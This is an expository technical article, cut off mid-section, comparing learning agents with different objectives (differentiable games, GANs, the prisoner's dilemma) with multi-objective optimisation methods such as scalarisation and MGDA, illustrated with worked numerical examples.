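# Cooperation among learning agents with different objectives, compared with multi-objective optimisation

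## One objective, several objectives, several agents

Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing one number, a measure of error that their designers chose. Some systems instead train several learners, or several parts of one program, at the same time, each with its own number to reduce. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce realistic images.

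Learning agents with different objectives each improve through machine learning. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes the outcomes the agents may reach. Multi-objective optimisation, a related field, also deals with several objectives at once, but a single optimiser makes every decision.

Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*, an essay on AI safety, argues that agents with different goals would presumably settle on some compromise between those goals if they could talk freely and agree on how each would behave. A single optimiser weighing the same goals could have picked that compromise directly, which is why the two approaches are worth comparing. But agents in training can seldom bargain freely, so they often fail to reach the compromise, and in some systems the designer needs them not to reach it.

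### One loss

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large neural network has billions. The loss is one number, computed from the parameters and the training data, that grows as the model's answers get worse. (Where the number measures success, the usual word is reward, and training pushes it up.) The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope, computes the slopes again, and repeats:

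new θ = old θ − α × gradient

Here θ stands for the parameters and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A model multiplies its input by a single parameter θ, and its only training example has input 1 and correct answer 3. With squared error, the loss is (θ − 3)². At θ = 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is 2(θ − 3) = −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves θ to 0.6 and reduces the loss to 5.76. The second moves θ to 1.08 and reduces the loss to about 3.69, and further steps bring θ closer to 3.

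With one loss, progress is easy to recognise because it means the loss has fallen. Under mild conditions and with small enough steps, gradient descent converges to a point where the gradient is zero, though not necessarily to the point with the lowest loss. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) uses this standard convergence result as the baseline for studying several losses.

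### Several losses, one optimiser

Designers often want more than one thing from the same model. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the examples of a vision system that has to outline the objects in a picture and estimate how far away they are, and of language models that should be helpful, harmless and honest. Even a single task can have several losses. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) covers image classification, image generation and the modification of molecules, each trained with more than one loss term. In all these cases, one optimiser adjusts a single set of parameters.

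With several objectives, there is no longer a single ranking from worse to better. Suppose three versions of a model have the loss pairs (2, 5), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The version with (3, 3) is better than the one with (4, 4) because both its losses are lower. The losses alone don't determine whether (2, 5) or (3, 3) is better, since each is lower on one objective. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other available outcome improves one objective without making another worse, so (2, 5) and (3, 3) are both Pareto optimal here.

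Somebody then has to choose among the Pareto optimal outcomes, usually by giving each objective a weight. Chen and colleagues note that harmlessness might get more weight in a customer-service application, and accurate reasoning more in an educational tool. The simplest method, a form of scalarisation, multiplies each loss by its weight, adds them up and runs ordinary gradient descent on the total. This reduces the problem to a single loss, but a weighted sum cannot reach every Pareto optimal compromise.

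Multi-objective optimisation can involve any number of interested parties. In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, help train one shared model. Chen and colleagues count performance on each client as a separate objective, so the training is multi-objective optimisation if a single procedure sets the shared parameters.

### Several losses, several agents

Control can also be divided among several agents. In a differentiable game, as *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) defines it, each agent, or player, controls its own block of the parameters and has its own loss to minimise. Each loss may depend on every agent's parameters, so an agent's results depend partly on what the others do. Letcher points out that the agents may be internal components of one system.

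A small example shows how much the division of control matters. Let a be the effort that a first agent spends on helping a second, and b the effort that the second spends on helping the first. Effort costs the agent who makes it, and each agent would like to receive an effort of 2:

- first loss: L₁ = a² + (b − 2)²
- second loss: L₂ = b² + (a − 2)²

Suppose two losses depend on parameters a and b, with L₁ = a² + (b − 2)² and L₂ = b² + (a − 2)². A single optimiser that controls both parameters and minimises L₁ + L₂ settles at a = b = 1, where each loss is 2. Now keep the same loss functions but split control, so that one agent sets a to minimise L₁ and another sets b to minimise L₂. The first agent cannot affect the term (b − 2)², so the slope of its loss is 2a, and it moves a to zero. The second agent moves b to zero for the same reason, and each loss is then 4.

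If the agents start at the compromise, a = b = 1, with a learning rate of 0.1, each moves downhill on its own loss, to 0.8. But both losses rise from 2 to 2.08, because each agent's move lowers its own loss by less than the other's move raises it. A naive learner is an agent that improves its own objective in this way, treating the others as fixed.

The point a = b = 0 is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can do better by changing only its own parameters. It is not Pareto optimal, since a = b = 1 is better for both. Even a Pareto optimal outcome may not be a plausible bargain. If the single optimiser puts three quarters of the weight on L₁, it chooses a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, with losses of 0.5 and 4.5. This outcome is Pareto optimal, since no other outcome lowers one loss without raising the other, but the second agent's loss is higher than the 4 it gets without an agreement. Free bargaining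 would therefore lead to only some of the compromises open to a single optimiser.

| | One objective | Multi-objective optimisation | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | one | several | several |
| Control of the parameters | one optimiser has all of them | one optimiser has all of them | each agent has its own share |
| Aim of each step | lower the loss | lower a chosen mix of the losses | lower each agent's own loss, with the others held still |
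| Usual idea of a solution | a minimum | a Pareto optimal outcome | a Nash equilibrium |

In the example, the two agents' combined step happens to descend the function a² + b², which is the total cost of effort without the benefits. Usually no such function exists. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* points out that the combined gradient of a game may not be the gradient of any single function, and that the agents therefore may not converge.

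### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, built a model of exactly this kind. One network, the generator G, turns random noise z into a sample, for instance an image. The other, the discriminator D, receives an image x and outputs the probability that x came from the real data and not from the generator. One value function scores the pair:

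V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real images in the first term and over random noise in the second. Using natural logarithms, V is about −0.21 for a discriminator that outputs 0.9 for real images and 0.1 for generated ones, and about −1.39 for one that outputs 0.5 for every image. Training alternates between gradient steps that adjust the discriminator to raise V and steps that adjust the generator to lower it. The inventors compared the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters, each improving because the other does.

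In this form the GAN is a zero-sum game, in which the two agents' losses always add up to zero. Multi-objective optimisation is useless here because every outcome is Pareto optimal, and an optimiser that weighted the losses equally would have nothing to minimise. Learning happens only because control of the parameters is divided between the agents. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) treats the GAN as a game for the same reason, since each player's loss depends on parameters that it cannot set.

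The theory behind the method has two steps. First hold the generator fixed and look for the best discriminator. For any image x, that discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities (strictly, densities) of x under the real data and under the generator. An image three times as likely in the data as in the generator's output should get ¾. Then put this ideal discriminator back into V and ask what the generator should do. V becomes −log 4 plus a term that measures how far apart the two distributions are, and this term is zero only when they coincide. So at the ideal equilibrium the generated distribution matches the data exactly, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

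The convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update, and that each update adjusts the generator's probability distribution directly. Real training adjusts the parameters of finite networks, so the guarantee does not apply, and in practice the two networks can cycle instead of converging.

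Practitioners also changed the generator's loss. Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed in 2014 that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which Goodfellow describes as the non-saturating version.

The discriminator computes a raw score for each generated image, then converts it into D, the probability that the image is real. The slope of the generator's original loss with respect to that score has size D, and the slope of the new loss has size 1 − D. For an image that the discriminator rates at 0.01, the generator's training signal therefore grows from 0.01 to 0.99. Both losses push the score in the same direction. But the new loss is no longer the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed, so the game is no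 longer zero-sum, and some outcomes now give both networks a lower loss than the equilibrium does.

GANs are no longer typical of how generative models learn. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes, contrasts them with diffusion models and the transformers behind today's language models, which optimise a fixed objective. GANs are still the most closely studied case of one system with two objectives, and they can also include multi-objective optimisation. In *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators*, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) trained one generator against several discriminators and treated the losses it received from them as a multi-objective problem.

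### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of agents who miss a good compromise is much older than machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) attributes it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. In the familiar story a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately and offers each a better deal for confessing, whatever the other does. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing as defecting. With the customary numbers, where higher is better and the first number in each cell belongs to Row:

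| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, but it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal.

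A single optimiser choosing both moves would never pick mutual defection. With equal weights, it compares totals of 6, 5, 5 and 2 and chooses mutual cooperation. With more than 60% of the weight on Row's payoff, it has Row defect while Column cooperates. That outcome is also Pareto optimal, but it is bad for Column. Games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so are called social dilemmas. The effort example above is a social dilemma with continuous choices instead of two moves.

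In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the players did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described a strategy now called GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Against GRIM, a player who defects gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Nash observed that two players using GRIM are in equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. If both know which round is the last, the case for defecting applies to that round, then to the round before it, and so on back to the first.

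Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the iterated game. Simple selfish learners tend to end up in mutual defection.

### From common interest to pure conflict

The scope for cooperation depends on how far the agents' interests overlap. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places games on a scale from common-interest games, in which whatever is better for one agent is better for all, to pure conflict, of which the zero-sum game is the standard form. Mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, lie in between. "General-sum" is the broader label for games in which agents may gain or lose together.

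Most situations fall between fully shared and fully opposed interests. If two players have two moves each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues find some common interest in the vast majority of them. Adding a third player usually creates more common interest, since two of the three can then cooperate, even if only against the other one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* classes families, sports teams and workplaces as mixed because the goals of the people in them only partly align.

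Agents with the same objective can still settle on a poor outcome. Suppose two agents each receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If both have settled on B, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, even though both would do better with A. A single optimiser controlling both choices would switch them to A together.

Here, cooperation means joint behaviour that leaves every agent better off than if each had only responded selfishly to the others. It is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game. The definition covers only the agents' outcomes, but their behaviour may also affect other people. Collusion is cooperation that harms the agents' designer or third parties, as when two sellers' pricing programs keep prices high and customers pay more.

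In a GAN with the non-saturating loss, both networks can have lower losses than at the ideal equilibrium while the generator produces useless images. With a factor of ½ in front of both losses, following Goodfellow, the discriminator's loss at that equilibrium is about 0.69 and the generator's about 0.35. If the generator produces only grey squares, and the discriminator gives real photographs a 0.99 probability of being real and grey squares 0.6, the discriminator's loss falls to about 0.46 and the generator's to about 0.26. A single optimiser that controlled both networks and minimised the sum of their losses would move towards a solution like this. Ordinary GAN training moves away from it, because the discriminator can lower its own loss further by rating the grey squares lower.

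## Theory: what counts as a solution in multi-objective optimisation and in a game

Every slope of a single loss is zero at its lowest point. Two losses that depend on the same two parameters have four slopes in total, and usually no point makes all four zero. Multi-objective optimisation and game theory therefore each use a different, weaker condition to define a solution.

### Which slopes have to cancel

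In the effort example, L₁ = a² + (b − 2)² and L₂ = b² + (a − 2)². The four slopes are:

| | Slope in a | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|
| **L₁** | 2a | 2(b − 2) |
| **L₂** | 2(a − 2) | 2b |

The first agent controls a and the second controls b. At a critical point of a game, each agent's loss has zero slope in that agent's own parameters, so here only 2a and 2b have to be zero. This happens only at a = b = 0, which is also the Nash equilibrium. At that point, the slope of each agent's loss in the other agent's parameter is −4. Each loss would therefore fall quickly if the other agent made more effort, but neither agent controls the other's effort.

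A single optimiser can use all four slopes, and the matching condition is Pareto stationarity. In the definition that Chen and colleagues give, a point is Pareto stationary if some weights λ₁, …, λₘ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, make the weighted sum of the full gradients zero:

λ₁∇L₁ + … + λₘ∇Lₘ = 0

Here ∇L is the gradient of L in all the parameters, including those that other agents would control in a game. At a = b = 1 the gradients are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and weights of ½ cancel them. At a = b = 0 they are (0, −4) and (−4, 0), and no weights cancel them. Solving the equation for every choice of weights gives a = 2λ₂ and b = 2λ₁. These compromises form a line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), which does not contain the Nash equilibrium.

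In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) describe Nash equilibrium as a notion of individual rationality and Pareto optimality as a notion of collective rationality. They note that, in general, neither implies the other.

The two conditions are the same for parameters that affect only one loss. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) studies networks that have a shared part and a separate part for each task. Its version of Pareto stationarity requires that a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients on the shared parameters be zero, and that each task's loss have zero gradient in that task's own parameters. The second requirement is also the game's condition. Giving each separate part to its own agent would not change it, because no other task's loss depends on that part. The conditions therefore differ only for parameters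 that affect several losses.

Pareto stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not generally sufficient. Chen and colleagues note that it is sufficient when all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and all the weights are positive. Ramos (2019), in *Nash equilibria strategies and equivalent single-objective optimization problems*, notes that zero slopes are likewise in general necessary for an equilibrium in a game, but not sufficient. For example, an agent with the loss −a² has zero slope at a = 0, which is its worst choice.

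*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the zero-slope condition only to equilibria in the interior of the allowed range. A probability can't go below 0, so an agent may stop at 0 even though the slope implies that a lower value would be better. For such cases, *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses a weaker form of stationarity, in which no permitted move gives the agent a first-order improvement.

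### A step that lowers every loss

If no weights cancel the gradients, some small step lowers every loss at once. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds such a step. Désidéri (2012) introduced it to a wider readership in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*.

Call the gradients g₁, …, gₘ. A small step d changes loss i by about gᵢ·d, the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A cautious optimiser would choose d so that even the loss that gains least from the step gains as much as possible:

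minimise over d the largest of gᵢ·d + ½‖d‖²

‖d‖ is the length of the step. The term ½‖d‖² is a charge for length, since without it any useful step would look twice as good when doubled. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) starts from this problem and solves it by duality, in three moves:

1. The largest of several numbers equals the largest weighted average of them. The optimiser can therefore maximise over weights λ instead of over individual losses.
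2. The problem is convex in d and linear in λ, so the order of minimising and maximising makes no difference. Fix the weights first and write g for the weighted average of the gradients. The best step is then d = −g, and the value of the problem is −½‖g‖².
3. Maximising −½‖g‖² over the weights means making g as short as possible.

MGDA moves against the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If two gradients are drawn as arrows from the origin, their weighted averages form the line segment between the two tips, and MGDA picks the point on that segment nearest the origin. If that point is the origin, the algorithm stops. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) proves that the current parameters are Pareto stationary in this case, and that otherwise the step lowers every loss.

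With two losses there is a formula, which Sener and Koltun use as a building block for larger problems. The weight on g₁ is

λ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

cut off at 0 and 1. Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1). The difference g₂ − g₁ is (−1.5, 1), its dot product with g₂ is 1.75, and its squared length is 3.25. So λ is about 0.54, and the combined gradient is

0.54 × (1, 0) + 0.46 × (−0.5, 1) ≈ (0.31, 0.46)

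The dot product of this vector with either gradient is about 0.31, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a step against it lowers both losses by about 0.031. A step against g₁ alone would lower the first loss by 0.1 but raise the second by 0.05.

Adding the two gradients would also have worked here, but it can fail when the losses have different scales. Multiply the second loss by ten, so that g₂ = (−5, 10). The sum of the gradients is now (−4, 10), and a step against it raises the first loss. MGDA puts about 96% of the weight on g₁ and moves against (0.74, 0.44), which again lowers both losses at the same rate. *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization* describes these rates as "often equal by construction", but there are exceptions. With gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), the formula gives g₁ a weight of 1.5, the cut-off reduces it to 1, and the step uses g₁ alone. The second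 loss then falls twice as fast as the first.

When MGDA starts at the Nash equilibrium of the effort example, it computes weights of ½ and a step direction of (2, 2), so it raises both efforts. Repeated small steps follow a straight line to a = b = 1. Naive learners that start at a = b = 1 move along the same line in the opposite direction.

MGDA stops at whichever Pareto stationary point it reaches first, so a designer who wants a particular compromise has to specify a preference. A weighted sum can't express every preference. Suppose the available loss pairs are (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0), all of which are Pareto optimal. Any weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3, while at least one of the extreme pairs always has a weighted average of 2 or less, so no weights select the middle pair. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted loss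 instead of the sum. With equal weights, the largest losses in the three pairs are 4, 3 and 4, so the minimum is at (3, 3). However, the function being minimised has kinks, which slow gradient descent.

### Splitting the variables between players

Setting up a game requires deciding which player controls which variables, a step that Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, call territory splitting. It does not require weights on the objectives. The scale of the losses does not affect the solution, because multiplying one player's loss by ten, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation to it, leaves that player's best choices unchanged and so leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

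But the equilibrium depends on how the variables are split between the agents. In the effort example, suppose the agents swap controls, so that each sets the effort the other has to make. Each then demands 2, the amount it would like to receive, and the equilibrium moves from a = b = 0 to a = b = 2. Both losses are again 4, now because the agents make too much effort rather than too little.

Binois and colleagues note that Nash equilibria generically do not lie on the Pareto front, the set of loss values that Pareto optimal outcomes achieve. One exception is when the variables are split so that a single player controls all of them. The paper warns that an arbitrary split can have unknown effects, and suggests giving each variable to the player whose loss it influences most. This rule would restore the original split only if each effort influenced the loss of the agent making it more than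 the loss of the agent receiving it, but at a = b = 1 the two influences are equal in size.

Engineers have used both approaches in sequence. An earlier report by Désidéri, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)* (2009), treats a design problem in which each discipline has its own criterion. In a cooperative phase, MGDA improves all the criteria until the design reaches the Pareto set. The engineer can stop there or go on to a competitive phase, a Nash game in which the design variables are split among the disciplines. For cases where one discipline is fragile or especially important, Désidéri had previously devised a split that lets a secondary discipline improve while doing the least possible damage to the primary one. Here the engineer designs the split to get a particular result from the game.

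A Nash equilibrium can also serve as the starting point for a compromise. Binois and colleagues describe a rule that takes the equilibrium as the outcome if the players fail to agree, and the lowest value each loss could reach as the ideal. The rule selects the Pareto optimal outcome that moves every player the same fraction of the way from the equilibrium to the ideal. In the effort example, the equilibrium losses are (4, 4) and the ideal is (0, 0). The rule selects (2, 2), which is halfway for both players and results from the compromise a = b = 1.

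### The prisoner's dilemma

With the payoffs used earlier, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and also the only outcome that isn't Pareto optimal. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are Pareto optimal because the defector gets 5 and would get less in any other outcome. The Pareto criterion therefore rules out the outcome that selfish players reach, but it doesn't help choose among the other three.

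The slopes show why neither player leaves mutual defection. Let p be the probability that Row cooperates and q the probability that Column does. Row's average payoff is

1 − p + 4q − pq

and Column's is the same with p and q exchanged. These are rewards, so each player wants to go up. At mutual defection, p = q = 0, Row's gradient is (−1, 4) and Column's is (4, −1). A single optimiser would raise both probabilities, and moving each from 0 to 0.1 would lift both payoffs from 1 to 1.29. Row alone can use only the −1, which points towards less cooperation, and p is already at 0.

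The 4q term in Row's payoff makes the equilibrium so poor, and Row can't influence it. By So and Ma's definition, two versions of a payoff are strategically equivalent if they differ only by terms that the player's own choice can't affect. Removing 1 + 4q from Row's payoff leaves −p − pq, and we can do the same for Column. This changes neither player's incentives, so naive learners would behave in the same way. But mutual defection now gives each player 0, the highest payoff in the new game, so it is Pareto optimal. We therefore can't tell from the behaviour of naive learners whether their equilibrium is good or bad for them.

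### Pure conflict and the GAN

Every outcome of a two-player zero-sum game is Pareto optimal, so the Pareto criterion doesn't distinguish between them. The gradients of the two losses are opposite at every point, so weights of ½ always cancel them. MGDA applied to a GAN in its original zero-sum form would therefore stop before its first step and return the randomly initialised networks. The game's own condition for a solution can still distinguish between outcomes, because it uses only the gradient of each network's loss with respect to that network's own parameters.

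With the non-saturating loss, the Pareto criterion does rank outcomes, and it ranks the wrong ones higher. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, writes both networks' objectives as losses to minimise. Averaged over the images, they are:

- discriminator: −log D(real image) − log(1 − D(generated image))
- generator: −log D(generated image)

These are the losses from the end of the previous section without the factor of ½. Changing the generator loss does not move the fixed point of training, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted when they proposed the change. The table compares the generator at that point, which imitates the data perfectly, with one that produces only grey squares.

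| State | Score for real images | Score for generated images | Discriminator's loss | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Grey squares, lenient scores | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.926 | 0.511 |
| Grey squares, discriminator minimising its own loss | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 4.605 |

Both losses are lower in the second row than in the first. The discriminator's is lower because it now recognises real photographs with near certainty, and the generator's is lower because the discriminator gives its images 0.6 instead of 0.5.

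Changing the weights doesn't rescue realism. Suppose a single optimiser controls both networks and gives their losses positive weights w_D and w_G. If imitation is perfect, real and generated images look alike and have to get the same score, s. The weighted total is then

−w_D log s − w_D log(1 − s) − w_G log s

The optimiser can now replace the generated images with grey squares, keep their score at s, and raise the score of real photographs to almost 1. The first term drops to almost zero and the other two stay the same, so the total falls by nearly −w_D log s, which is positive for every s below 1 and every positive weight. With equal weights, the lowest total is about 1.91 for perfect imitation, at s = 2/3, and about 1.39 for grey squares, at s = ½. Tchebycheff scalarisation would not favour perfect imitation either, since both losses are higher with perfect imitation than with grey squares.

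Any images that the discriminator can tell apart from photographs would work as well as grey squares. Overlap between real and generated images only adds to the total, because the discriminator can't score them differently where they overlap.

In the third row of the table, a separate discriminator marks the grey squares down, which raises the generator's loss to 4.605. The generator can lower that loss only by changing its images. Neither network's loss rewards realism directly. The images become realistic when the discriminator can no longer find differences between them and real images, so the designer of a GAN needs the two networks' objectives to conflict. If the networks cooperated, they could both lower their losses without producing the realistic images the designer wants.

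This doesn't mean that training will reach the ideal equilibrium, and some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. But a designer who replaced the game with joint minimisation would be looking for the wrong solution.

### Nash equilibria as minimisers of a different problem

A Nash equilibrium is also a Pareto optimal point, but of a less obvious problem than minimising the players' losses. The solutions to the loss problem are the outcomes where no player's loss can be reduced without increasing another's. These can exclude every Nash equilibrium, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Feinstein and Rudloff (2021) explain in *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* that this happens because each player compares outcomes with the other players' strategies held fixed. That comparison can't be made from the losses alone, because they don't show which strategies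 were played.

Feinstein and Rudloff therefore add the strategies to the list and change the rule for comparing two outcomes. Outcome x counts as at least as good as outcome y if, for some player, every other player uses the same strategy in both and that player's loss is no higher in x. If two or more players use different strategies in x and y, the rule doesn't rank the two outcomes. They prove that the minimisers under this rule are exactly the Nash equilibria. One outcome beats another only when a single player gains by changing strategy alone, and no player can do that at a Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds for every non-cooperative game, whatever the shape of the losses.

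Unlike an ordinary ranking, the new rule isn't transitive: A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row defecting while Column cooperates beats mutual cooperation, because only Row's move differs and Row gains. Mutual defection beats that outcome in turn, because only Column's move differs and Column gains. But mutual defection doesn't beat mutual cooperation, because both players' moves differ.

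In vector optimisation, an ordering cone is the set of changes from one outcome to another that count as "no better". For the usual Pareto comparison of two losses, it is the quadrant where neither loss decreases. This cone is convex, so the sum of any two members is also a member, which makes the ranking transitive. Feinstein and Rudloff's cone is the union of one convex cone per player, and it is not convex.

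Feinstein, Hey and Rudloff (2024), in *Approximating the set of Nash equilibria for convex games*, give a version that avoids the strange cone. For each player i, take an ordinary multi-objective problem with the objectives

(x₋ᵢ, −x₋ᵢ, fᵢ(x))

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies and fᵢ is player i's loss. No change in x₋ᵢ can lower both x₋ᵢ and −x₋ᵢ, so listing both pins the other players in place. What remains is to minimise fᵢ. The Pareto optimal points of this problem are player i's best responses to everything the others might do, and the Nash equilibria are the points that appear in every player's set.

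Feinstein and Rudloff work through a variant of odds and evens. Two players each name 0 or 1, with probabilities x₁ and x₂ of naming 1. Player 1 wins if the sum is even, so it prefers 1 when x₂ is above ½ and 0 when x₂ is below ½, and is indifferent at ½. Player 2's loss is |x₁ − x₂|, so its best response is always to copy player 1's probability. The game has three equilibria, (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1), and the method finds all of them. In the standard zero-sum version, where player 2 wins on odd sums, the only equilibrium is (½, ½), although every pair of probabilities is Pareto optimal for the original losses.

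The theorem unifies the two fields computationally, since algorithms for multi-objective problems can find every equilibrium of a game with linear losses and constraints, even when there are infinitely many. Most methods for games are designed to find just one. For convex games that meet some further conditions, Feinstein and colleagues compute a set that contains all the true equilibria. Any other point in the set is a near-equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a chosen small amount by switching strategies.

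Mutual defection still passes the new test and mutual cooperation still fails it, so an equilibrium need not be a good compromise between the players. The test also doesn't imply that some weighting of the players' losses would produce an equilibrium. Many multi-objective methods require only weak Pareto optimality, which rules out an outcome only if another is better on every objective. In the problems of Feinstein and colleagues, no outcome can be better than another on every objective, because x₋ᵢ and −x₋ᵢ cannot both decrease. Every allowed outcome is therefore weakly Pareto optimal, and the weaker test cannot distinguish equilibria from other outcomes.

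### Games that reduce to one objective

Equilibria can always be described with a single number. *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines a distance from equilibrium based on the players' best responses, then searches for its lowest value. A simple measure of this kind adds up what each player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 4 at mutual cooperation, 1 when only one player defects and 0 at mutual defection. But minimising such a function requires knowing every player's payoffs, and players pursuing their own interests won't necessarily reduce it.

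A game is an exact potential game if there is a single function Φ that changes, whenever one player switches strategy, by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A switch that helps the player therefore raises Φ, and the equilibria are the points where no single player's switch can raise it. With finitely many players and strategies, Φ has a maximum, so at least one equilibrium exists without randomised strategies. Ismaili (2018), in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, traces the idea of potential games to Robert Rosenthal's work on congestion games, in which players share resources such as roads.

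For agents that learn by gradient steps, the potential Φ acts as a shared objective. Each agent's slope in its own parameters equals the slope of Φ in those parameters, so the agents jointly climb Φ even though each follows only its own slope. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) uses this equivalence, which in its setting holds up to a scaling factor. A smooth two-player game with one parameter each, a and b, has a potential exactly when the effect of b on the first agent's own slope equals the effect of a on the second agent's own slope. In the effort example both effects are zero, and the potential (here a loss) is the total cost of effort, a² + b².

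The prisoner's dilemma also passes the test. Its potential is −p − q − pq, which equals −3 at mutual cooperation, −1 when one player defects and 0 at mutual defection. When Row switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator, Row's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the potential rises from −3 to −1, a gain of 2 in both cases. So the standard example of failed cooperation reduces to a single objective, which is highest at mutual defection. The potential omits the 4q in Row's payoff and the 4p in Column's because each term depends only on the other player's choice.

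Ramos finds that controllers of a physical system can also have a common function without a common interest. Several controllers act on different regions of a material through which something like heat spreads. Each has a target for the whole material and an objective that also penalises its own control effort. If all of them measure the distance from their targets in the same way, the unique Nash equilibrium also minimises a single function, even though the targets differ.

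A miniature version has two people heating one room. The temperature above that outside is v₁ + v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are their efforts and a negative effort means cooling. One wants 9 degrees and the other wants 3. Each has a loss of half the squared effort plus half the squared distance from the target. At the equilibrium, one heats with v₁ = 5 while the other cools with v₂ = −1, the room is at 4 degrees, and the losses are 25 and 1. This point minimises the potential

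½v₁² + ½v₂² + ½(v₁ + v₂)² − 9v₁ − 3v₂

But with v₁ = 4.5 and v₂ = −0.5, the room would be just as warm and both losses would be lower, at about 22.6 and 0.6. The two still partly undo each other's work at the minimum of their common function.

Some games combine the two fields by giving each of several players several objectives. In one of Ismaili's examples, shopkeepers care about both sales and the natural resources left for later. In such games, a player's response only has to be Pareto optimal among the moves open to that player, so there may be several acceptable responses, where a single objective would usually leave one. Ismaili shows that this increases the number of equilibria, which averages 2⁵ = 32 in randomly generated games with five players and two acceptable responses each. A potential still describes the equilibria, but it has to be a list with one entry per objective.

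The original GAN can't have an exact potential, a single function whose slopes match those of both networks. It is a zero-sum game, so the two networks' losses are opposites. The two effects in the test are therefore opposites too, and they can be equal only if both are zero. That would require each network's own slopes to stay the same whatever the other network did, but the discriminator's slopes depend on the images it receives, and the generator's depend on the scores those images get.

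## Theory: what happens when every agent follows its own gradient

The original GAN has no exact potential, so its two networks are not descending a single function. The standard proof that gradient descent converges requires such a function, so it does not apply to the original GAN.

### Why one loss settles

Suppose the slopes of a loss L never change faster than some rate K as the parameters move. One gradient step with learning rate α then lowers the loss by at least

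α(1 − αK/2) × ‖∇L‖²

This amount is positive whenever α is below 2/K and the gradient is not zero. In the one-parameter example (θ − 3)², K is 2, α is 0.1 and the squared slope at the start is 36. The formula gives a drop of 3.24, which is exactly the fall from 9 to 5.76.

A loss with a lowest value can't keep dropping like this forever, so the gradient has to shrink towards zero. Letcher adds two conditions that guarantee the parameters themselves converge. The loss has to be coercive, meaning it rises without limit as the parameters grow, so they can't drift to infinity. It also has to be analytic (given locally by a power series) or have isolated critical points.

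With several agents, the simultaneous gradient lists each agent's slopes in its own parameters:

ξ = (∇₁L₁, …, ∇ₙLₙ)

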